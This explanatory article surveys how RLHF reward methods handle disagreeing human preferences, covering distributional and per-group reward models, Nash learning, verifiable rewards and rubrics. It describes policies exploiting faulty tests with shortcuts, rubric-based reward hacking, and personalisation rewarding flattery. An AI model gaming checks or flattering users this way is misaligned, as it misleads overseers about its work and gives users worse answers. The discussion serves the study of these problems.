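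With human judges, an easier check is to report their ratings by group at several stages of training. If every group's ratings start to fall at about the same point, model error is the more likely cause. If one group's ratings keep rising while another's fall, aggregation is a plausible explanation, but the reward model may also be less accurate for a group that supplied few of the labels. In that case, collecting more labels from that group would help.

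## Can training keep the disagreement instead of averaging it?

Training can keep the disagreement, but a developer who wants to give everyone the same answer still has to resolve it at some point. Some proposed methods replace the single score for each response with a range of scores, some fit a separate reward function to each group or person, and others train on comparisons without using scores.

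### A range of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, gives each response a probability distribution over scores. The spread represents differences in hidden context and not a shortage of data, so it remains however many comparisons the developer collects. In one version, the network gives each response x a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and predicts

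P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, the predicted share is 92 percent when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64 percent when both are 2. Another version assigns probabilities to a list of evenly spaced scores, so its distributions can have several peaks.

In the simulation described earlier, a divisive option wins half the time against both a weak alternative and a strong one. No single score can produce this pattern, but a wide distribution of scores can. The method correctly gave these options a high variance.

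Siththaranjan and colleagues also estimate how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, using

r² = Var[μ] / (Var[μ] + E[σ²]),

the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. They tested this on the dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

| Training labels | r², mean and variance | r², list of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
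| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the conflict, even though the data did not record which instruction applied to each label. But their r² values for the same labels were quite different, so r² is better for comparing datasets than for measuring disagreement in absolute terms.

A developer can use the spread in training by replacing the mean with a low quantile, such as the score that a response exceeds in 99 percent of hidden contexts. For a normal distribution, this is μ − 2.33σ. One test prompt was a request for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The model gave the harmful article a higher mean than the refusal, but also a higher variance, so the refusal's low quantile was higher.

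| Model trained on both kinds of label | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, ranked by low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best version reduced failures from 47 to 25 out of 187. Both versions did worse than the standard model when they ranked responses by the mean, so the improvement came entirely from using the quantile. These figures measure how the reward models rank existing responses, not what a policy trained against them would write.

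A low quantile gives each response one fixed number, so it is an ordinary reward function that any algorithm can maximise. It scores a response by the opinion of its strongest critics instead of the average opinion. This helps with harmful requests, but it also penalises harmless responses that divide people. Suppose half the users value blunt comments at 1 and the other half at 0, while everyone values moderate comments at 0.4. Blunt comments have the higher mean, but moderate ones score higher on the low quantile.

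The method also doesn't record who is on each side. Its formula treats the two scores in a comparison as independent draws, although the same annotator judges both responses. Suppose two blunt replies are identical except for a spelling mistake in one. Everyone prefers the correctly spelled reply, including people who dislike bluntness. But if each reply's score has a standard deviation of 2, the correctly spelled reply's mean must be 6.6 higher before the model predicts that 99 percent of people will prefer it. And if annotators split evenly on every pair of responses, equal means fit the data with any spread, so the method can't distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one.

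*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a similar approach, in which a language model assigns probabilities to whole-number ratings. Labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" can tie the ratings to absolute quality, which would make scores comparable between prompts. The paper reports accuracy 2.9 to 7.4 percent higher than earlier reward models on standard benchmarks. It also argues that distributions with several peaks can capture disagreement among annotators, but its loss function does not tie the peaks to real groups. For example, if annotators split evenly between A and B, the loss can be minimized by always giving B a 5 and giving A a 1 or a 9 with equal probability, or by doing the same with A and B swapped.

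### A reward function for each group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) fit several reward functions instead of one. They prove a lower bound on how much a group loses, measured by its own reward function, when the policy trains on a single pooled reward. The bound is higher for groups with more distinctive preferences and for groups that supply less of the data.

They illustrate this with film reviews. The majority wanted positive text and did not care about length, while the minority wanted short text and did not care about sentiment. A policy trained on the pooled reward produced very positive text but did not meet the minority's preference for brevity, even though a short positive review would have pleased both groups.

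To find the groups, Chakraborty and colleagues use expectation-maximisation. This procedure alternates between working out which reward model best explains each annotator's choices and refitting the models accordingly. They then train one policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off:

min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

They report that this max-min policy outperformed existing methods in tests with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, two small language models.

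The earlier 30/70 example shows how the objective works. The minority values response y 4 units more than y′, and everyone else values it 1 unit less. Suppose each group values its less preferred response at 0. A policy that gives y with probability q is then worth 4q to the minority and 1 − q to the majority. Ignoring the KL penalty, the worse-off group does best when these are equal, at q = 0.2. Both groups then get 0.8, so average welfare is also 0.8, compared with 1.2 for always giving y.

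This result depends on each group's zero point. If we subtract 2 from both of the minority's scores, the max-min policy gives y 60 percent of the time. An arbitrary zero point is harmless with a single reward model, but the max-min objective compares one group's reward level with another's, so a developer has to decide when two groups are equally well off.

Group size has no effect on the objective, so the policy would be the same if the minority made up 3 percent of people instead of 30. This protects small groups whose preferences would barely affect a pooled reward, but it equally protects a small group that wants something harmful.

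A standard minimax argument shows that, with a KL penalty, the max-min policy is also optimal for a single reward function, some weighted sum of the groups' scores. The max-min objective determines the weights, whereas in multi-objective RLHF, which *MPO* (2025) describes alongside the max-min method, the developer sets them directly. In both cases, someone has supplied the weights that Harsanyi's theorem left open, either by choosing numbers or by choosing to protect the worst-off group.

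Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative that skips the grouping step and looks for a small set of reward functions whose combined choices match the observed shares. In the earlier population, 55 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C and 45 percent rank them B, C, A. One reward function for each ranking, weighted 55 and 45, reproduces all three pairwise shares exactly, which no Bradley-Terry model can do. But the shares do not always identify the groups. If people compare a blunt, a moderate and a gentle comment on a draft and every pair splits evenly, half of them could rank the comments blunt, moderate, gentle and the rest the reverse. The shares would be the same if half ranked them moderate, blunt, gentle and the rest the reverse.

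Once developers have several reward functions, they can show a user several answers, choose the policy that best matches the user's stated preference, or pick a policy at random for each request. They can also combine the answers into a consensus statement, but that requires deciding again how much each group counts.

### A reward function for each person

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model an extra input, z, that represents a person's hidden context.

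1. An encoder network takes several comparisons by one person and produces a probability distribution over z.
2. The reward model scores responses for a given z. These scores predict the person's choices through the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. Training raises the probability of the recorded choices and charges a KL penalty for moving the distribution of z away from a fixed starting distribution.
4. The policy also receives z as an input and learns to maximise the corresponding score.

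This requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person, but nothing else about them, such as age, nationality or income. For a fixed z, the model gives each response one score, so each person has an ordinary reward function again. Distributional preference learning can't provide a reward function for each person, because it predicts how much scores vary but not which score a particular person would give.

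A few comparisons can be enough to identify a person's preference when people differ in only one way. Suppose half the users want detailed answers, half want short ones, and each person picks their preferred style 80 percent of the time. The majority of three choices will match a person's preferred style about 90 percent of the time. But real users also differ over tone, formatting, politics and much else, and a comparison that reveals one of these preferences may reveal little about the others.

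Poddar and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robot tasks and two language tasks with conflicting preferences. On the language tasks, they report a 10 to 25 percent improvement over standard reward modelling and distributional preference learning. The distribution over z also shows where uncertainty remains about a person, so a developer can choose the most informative questions. Choosing questions this way reduced the number of comparisons needed from each new person in the simulated tasks.

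Scale causes trouble here too, because the fitted scores can be much larger for some people than for others, which makes it harder to train one policy for everyone. Poddar and colleagues use a pairwise classification scheme to keep the scores within bounds. This helps training, but a common scale doesn't show that two people care equally about their preferences.

The method can fail altogether when there are too few comparisons per person. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, find that the reward model may learn to ignore z and revert to one score for everyone. The penalty in step 3 helps explain why, because it grows as z carries more information about a person, and a handful of choices may not improve the predictions enough to offset it. To address this, they invent an opposite for each annotator, who makes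 every choice the other way, and use this mirror-image relationship to guide the encoder. They report that this reduces the problem and improves predictions.

Training a separate model for each person would avoid any sharing, but few users would make the roughly 2,000 comparisons that the reward models of Gao and colleagues needed to do noticeably better than chance. Park, Liu and Kong (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, treat this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A model fitted to everyone is biased for each person, while a model fitted to one person has too little data to be reliable. As compromises, they propose either learning a representation that different people's reward models share or grouping similar people and training a model for each group.

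Park and colleagues also consider how to combine the resulting reward models, and give guarantees about how much data this requires. In another of their methods, annotators report their opinions as probabilities. This method uses mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules under which people benefit from being honest, and it ensures truthful reporting within their model. Borda's rule does not. The aggregation rule maximises a measure of social welfare, which someone has to choose.

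### Adapting to someone new

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, want a reward model to adapt to people unlike anyone in its training data. They give a transformer, the type of network used in language models, several of a new person's comparisons as input, and it predicts the person's next choice without retraining.

They prove that this can fail if the input contains only choices, even with unlimited examples. The proof concerns a simplified transformer, which averages the person's choices over the features of the responses and applies a fixed linear transformation. Choice probabilities level off as a preference gets stronger. Suppose someone cares four times as much about accuracy as about warmth, with Bradley-Terry weights of 4 and 1. Comparisons that vary one feature at a time then give average signals of 0.96 and 0.46, a ratio of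 only about two to one, so the network may sacrifice accuracy for warmth when the person would not.

Sun and colleagues overstate the result when they describe this as an information bottleneck in the choices themselves. Under their own assumptions, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to enough varied comparisons by the new person would recover both weights. The theorem therefore shows a weakness of the simplified network more than a limit on what can be learned from choices.

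Their remedy is to add response times. They assume that evidence for one option builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap, with random disturbances, until it reaches a threshold. Recording a choice as +1 or −1 then gives

average choice / average response time = 2 × reward gap.

The flattening cancels, so a linear transformation can recover the weights. The averages are over several people with the same preferences, so the theory applies more directly to types of people than to individuals.

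Sun and colleagues tested a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on simulated choices and on choices made by 42 participants in a food experiment. Each participant answered 60 to 200 questions, choosing each time between two options that each gave them one of two foods at random.

| Test | Accuracy from choices | Accuracy from choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, familiar types | 92.5% | 90.5% |
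| Simulated, new type | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food, new people, 4 examples | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| Food, new people, 8 examples | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Food, new people, 16 examples | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times helped much more in the simulation, which generated them from the assumed process. The food experiment is better evidence that real response times carry useful information, but adapting to someone new was easier there than it would be for a language model. The model received participants' ratings of every food as features, so it only had to learn how each person's ratings translated into choices between gambles. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to collect reliably.

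### When personal preferences are not enough

A personal reward function is most useful when the answer affects only one person, such as feedback on that person's own draft. Many outputs serve several people. A meeting summary goes to everyone who attended, and a company's chatbot needs a default style for visitors it has no data on. Developers also need common rules on harmful requests, because someone who asks for help with a fraud will score a helpful answer highly, while the victim supplies no comparisons. In such cases, someone still has to decide how much weight each personal reward function gets in a collective decision.

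Personalisation may also make flattery worse. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people receive and reinforce what they already believe, and note that some researchers want to limit it. The GPT-4o update showed how user ratings can reward agreement. In a pooled reward model, ratings from people who dislike flattery lower its score, but a model fitted to one person who enjoys flattery has no such ratings to offset that preference.

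Even one person's preferences may not fit a single value of z. If the encoder infers z only from someone's comparisons about grant applications, where they want blunt comments, the reward model will probably favor blunt comments on their wedding speech too. Developers can reduce this problem by recording the purpose of each request and including it in the model's input.

### Majority cycles

Methods that use no score at all start from a different problem. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three responses as follows:

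- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. For example, two thirds of people might prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Each response then wins half its comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. With equal scores, the optimal policy under a KL penalty is the reference model. If that model produces A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each, training leaves those probabilities unchanged, although people would prefer C to the model's responses about 62 percent of the time.

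Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the usual formulas for turning score differences into choice probabilities rule out such cycles in advance. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a preference model that predicts how often people prefer one response to another. It treats training as a game in which two policies respond to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response. The target is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can raise its payoff by changing its responses while the other stays the same.

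In the cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each response one third of the time. Against an opponent that always answers A, it wins half of the comparisons when it answers A (counting a tie as half a win), a third when it answers B and two thirds when it answers C, for an average of one half. The same holds against B and C, so no opponent can beat it more than half the time. A policy that always answered A would lose to C two thirds of the time.

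This distribution is called a maximal lottery, though it has other names, including the von Neumann winner. Social choice theorists introduced the idea long before RLHF. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the policy with the best worst-case win rate is a maximal lottery over all texts up to a given length.

The maximal lottery can differ sharply from a ranking by Borda score. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A to B, 70 percent prefer B to C and 55 percent prefer C to A. B has the highest Borda score, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks it first. But the lottery picks A 57 percent of the time, C 29 percent and B 14 percent. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B's share is small because C beats A by just 55 to 45 percent.

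A lottery does not remove the cycle. In the example with three equal groups, two thirds of people would prefer a particular alternative to whichever response the policy draws. Users who ask the same question may also get different answers by chance. This may be welcome in creative writing, but it is harder to defend in medical advice.

### Training towards the equilibrium

For a short list of responses, linear programming can find the maximal lottery directly. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the policy has to learn by competing against other policies. Training it only to beat its current self can make it cycle. When it mostly answers A, training favours C, then B, then A again.

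Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm, Nash-MD, in which the opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the initial one. If the current policy produces two responses 90 and 10 percent of the time and the initial policy produces each half the time, an equal-weight mixture produces them 75 and 25 percent of the time. Mixing in the initial policy keeps the opponent from following every swing in the current policy during training. Munos and colleagues prove that the algorithm's final policy converges to the equilibrium of a version of the game with KL penalties. The proof covers policies that can set each response's probability separately, which large networks can't do. They also tested neural-network versions on summarising Reddit posts.

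*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a more realistic kind of policy. It proves that a simple form of self-play converges, but finds that the process may be unstable. To address this, it uses a proximal point method, which solves a series of easier problems in which the policy stays close to its previous version. The paper also applies this method to language models.

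Nash learning gives up the fixed reward of classical reinforcement learning, because a response's payoff depends on the opponent. It still has a well-defined objective, and with a KL penalty the equilibrium is unique. At that equilibrium, the policy satisfies

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( P(y preferred to π\*) / β ),

where P(y preferred to π\*) is the chance that people prefer y to a response drawn from π\* itself. This has the same form as the optimal policy in standard RLHF, with a win rate in place of the reward. The final policy is therefore optimal for a kind of Borda score in which the alternatives are its own responses instead of those that annotators happened to see. Nobody can write that score down before training, because it depends on the policy that training produces.

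Nash learning is therefore less sensitive to the choice of alternatives. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the total probability of giving that answer. Near-copies can still matter, as Halpern and colleagues note. For example, if A and B split the vote evenly, a slight rewording of A that beats both by a tiny margin will receive all the probability.

The preference model is still a trained network, so a policy may find responses that it wrongly predicts people will prefer. It also learns only what share of people prefer each response, not who those people are or how strongly they feel. And it doesn't provide a standalone score for filtering responses or tracking progress across training runs.

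### When the majority's favourite is many people's last choice

Without a KL penalty, Nash learning always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one, however slim its majorities. In the 55/45 population, it always answers A, while a standard reward model ranks B first. With a KL penalty, it sometimes gives the other answers too. If the reference model produces A, B and C equally often, the equilibrium policy with β at 0.1 answers A 55 percent of the time, B 41 percent and C 4 percent. With β at 0.01, it answers A 99 percent of the time.

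| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer it to the other | 55% | 45% |
| People who rank it last | 45% | 0% |
| Share of comparisons it wins | 55% | 72.5% |
| Average welfare if A's supporters value B at 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Average welfare if A's supporters value B at 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The last two rows assume that everyone values their favourite response at 1 and their least favourite at 0. Then B gives higher average welfare unless A's supporters value B at less than about 0.18, which we can't tell from the pairwise shares. Nash learning has the smallest possible distortion, but that guarantee is for the worst population consistent with the data and doesn't mean A is better for this population. The max-min objective would mix A and B. Ignoring the KL penalty, it would give A 9 percent of the time if A's supporters value B at 0.9, and 47 percent of the time if they value it at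 0.1.

No rule does best on every row. A developer who thinks the majority should prevail will choose A, and one who wants to avoid giving people their last choice will choose B. If the developer can tell which group a user belongs to, they can give A to the first group and B to the second, so everyone gets their favourite. The developer still needs a rule for new users, who haven't made any comparisons yet.

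## Do checkable rewards and written rubrics restore the classical picture?

For some tasks, a program can check a response, so developers don't need people to judge which response is better. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs code through a set of tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call training on these results reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose reward had one part for a correct answer and another for writing out its reasoning in the required format.

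This is close to a classical reward function. The rule exists before training, gives the same response the same reward every time, and doesn't average conflicting preferences. The size of reward differences is also less of a problem, because a response can only pass or fail and the expected reward depends only on the probability of passing. The policy that passes most often is best whatever positive reward a pass earns, although under a KL penalty the size of that reward relative to β still matters.

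### When the check is wrong

Suppose a model must write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and every list in the tests is in ascending order. A function that returns the last number will pass. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), a paper on training a model to write programs for graphics chips, warns that models can exploit such loopholes without solving the task.

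More training doesn't correct this, because the objective gives every accepted response the same reward. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy produces real solutions and accepted shortcuts in the same ratio as the reference model. Suppose the reference model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts and finds a shortcut once in 100. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy uses the shortcut about 98.6 percent of the time and solves the problem about 1 percent of the time. Faulty tests therefore do the most damage on hard problems, where real solutions are rare.

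A check can also reject good work. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes coding environments that crash for reasons unrelated to the model. Zhipu's researchers record why each attempt failed and discard those where the environment crashed. If more than half of the attempts in a group are still valid, they repeat some of these to fill the gaps. Otherwise, they drop the group.

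Even a correct check may cover only part of what people want. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer gives no information about the quality of the reasoning behind it. Lambert mentions a request for a poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with g. A program can check the letters but not whether the poem is good.

### Criteria and weights

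Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extend RLVR to tasks without an answer key. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a language model has written. Another language model, the grader, decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

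One question in their medical data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total requirement of 780 units but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric awards 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 units and 3 for using the patient's data correctly, among other criteria, and deducts 1 for ignoring the risk of giving the full amount. An answer that applied the formula, used the patient's data and then recommended all 780 units would score 7. An answer that only recommended about 150 units would score at most 5.

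*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the general problem that a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. As one alternative, it considers grouping criteria so that a response earns nothing for a group unless it meets every criterion in it.

The dosing example has a right answer, so better criteria or weights could fix its rubric. They can't fix a rubric for people who want different things. For example, Ann and Bob might both want comments on a draft and agree on the criteria but not on the weights.

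| Criterion | Ann's weight | Bob's weight | Met by answer P | Met by answer Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the most serious problem | 5 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Is encouraging | 1 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Suggests a specific change | 2 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Is under 100 words | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |

P scores 0.7 and Q scores 0.3 with Ann's weights, and the reverse with Bob's. Ann and Bob agree about which criteria each answer meets, so a perfect grader would not resolve their disagreement. Averaging their weights gives both answers 0.5, the same tie that a Bradley-Terry model would learn from their split vote.

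Anyone can read a rubric's weights and object to them, which is hardly possible with a reward model's parameters. But somebody still has to choose the weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and they may choose weights that few other people would. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared experts' weights with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. Across 48 rubrics, the average rank correlation was only 0.195. In 10 of them it was negative, meaning that the criteria the panel rated more necessary tended to have lower weights.

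Giving every criterion the same weight is still a choice of weights. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), one answer explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours, but a less informative answer scores higher because its recommendation meets three overlapping criteria. Adding a reworded copy of a criterion has the same effect as raising its weight, much as near-duplicate responses can change the result of a Borda count.

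### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, to write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, based on reference answers. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 by hand. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. It wrote 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

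In one version, the grader checked each criterion separately and the formula added up the results. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave the response a single score from 1 to 10. The second version did best. Compared with a policy trained on 1-to-10 scores from a grader without a rubric, a policy trained this way scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, and 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench also uses rubrics, written by physicians, so GPQA-Diamond is the more independent test. But a single score loses the advantage of visible weights, because the weighting happens inside the grader.

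A smaller experiment compared sources of rubrics. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| Grader alone | 23.9% |
| Grader with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric from a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

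The weakest rubric method scored 32.0 percent against 31.7 percent for a grader with a reference answer, which hardly supports the claim by Gunjal and colleagues that even this method does significantly better. Their evidence better supports the finding that a model with a good answer to work from can write rubrics about as useful as those written by people.

In another comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent, so the weights seem to have mattered little for this benchmark. But the benchmark scores every response with one fixed set of physicians' weights, so it can't measure how changing the weights would affect users who disagree with those physicians.

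Policies can also learn to exploit rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model trained on medical rubrics with the model it started from, using GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they were not. Because training used a strong grader, the paper attributes the problem to omissions in the rubrics rather than grading errors. This is over-optimisation of a written reward, although doctors or patients might have judged the responses differently from the language models.

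### Agreement on criteria

A rubric breaks a broad judgement into narrow questions, which people should find easier to agree on. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals in finance and law, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria with weights from −10 to 10. Other experts reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9 percent as accurate, relevant and well constructed. Two experts and three language models then graded responses to 101 of the tasks.

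Three papers from 2026 report similar comparisons. In *FinResearchBench II*, financial analysts and language models applied rubrics for financial reports. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* compared the grader used in training with two of the paper's authors, and *Autorubric* compared two model graders with each other.

| Study | Graders compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Two experts | 0.59 |
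| Akyürek and colleagues | Experts and language models | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Analysts | 0.62 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Analysts and language models | 0.69 |
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* | Authors and a language model | 0.76 |
| *Autorubric* | Two language models | 0.53 |

Model graders apparently match experts about as well as experts match one another. The figures are higher than the 0.43 for experts who compared whole research reports, although the tasks were different. But these graders all worked from criteria someone had already chosen. Two lawyers can agree that an answer mentions a filing deadline and still disagree about whether that matters more than a clear explanation.

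### What developers use in 2026

Technical reports from 2026 describe a mixture of rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced conventional reward models, which output a single number, with rubrics and a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about a response before scoring it. According to the report, this needs only a minimal set of human annotations.

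In DeepSeek's method, the policy also acts as the generative reward model, and training improves it in both roles together. The score for a given response can therefore change during training, which a frozen grader would prevent.

Zhipu AI combines three kinds of reward for general tasks such as writing, translation and role-playing: fixed rules, trained reward models and generative reward models. According to *GLM-5*, trained reward models give steadier scores than generative ones but are easier for policies to exploit. Zhipu also uses responses written by human experts as examples of style, because training on model output alone tends to make text wordy and formulaic. In describing this reward system, *GLM-5* does not specify whether Zhipu trained the reward models on human comparisons.

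NVIDIA still includes a stage of RLHF in its training. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), it trained a generative reward model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, along with votes from Arena and synthetic safety data. Given two responses to a conversation, the model analyses their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA says that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and reduce the risk of exploitation. But they still learn from the choices of people who may disagree.

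For each prompt, NVIDIA compares every pair of the policy's responses, so 16 responses would require 120 comparisons. A response's reward can therefore depend on the other responses to the same prompt, which makes this method closer to Nash learning than to a classical reward.

| Model | Easily checked tasks | Other tasks | Role of human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and test cases | Rubrics and a generative reward model | A small set of annotations, of unstated kind |
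| GLM-5 | Verifiable environments and pass-or-fail judges | Rules, trained and generative reward models | Not stated for the reward models |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Verifiable rewards | Generative reward model | Human comparisons train the reward model |

A method's name does not always show what the reward is. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one stage of "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward" that covers mathematics and code but also safety and chat. Chat responses have no answer key, so a preference-trained model may score them, but the label does not specify this. *AgentOmnia* (2026) gives more detail about its reward system, which uses rule-based checks, rubric grading or both for each attempt at a task. If a rule-based check fails to run, a language model judges the attempt instead.

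*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that developers often document these practices only partly. DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and NVIDIA publish their models' weights, and their choices may not be typical of companies that keep their weights private, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lambert adds that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the collection methods.
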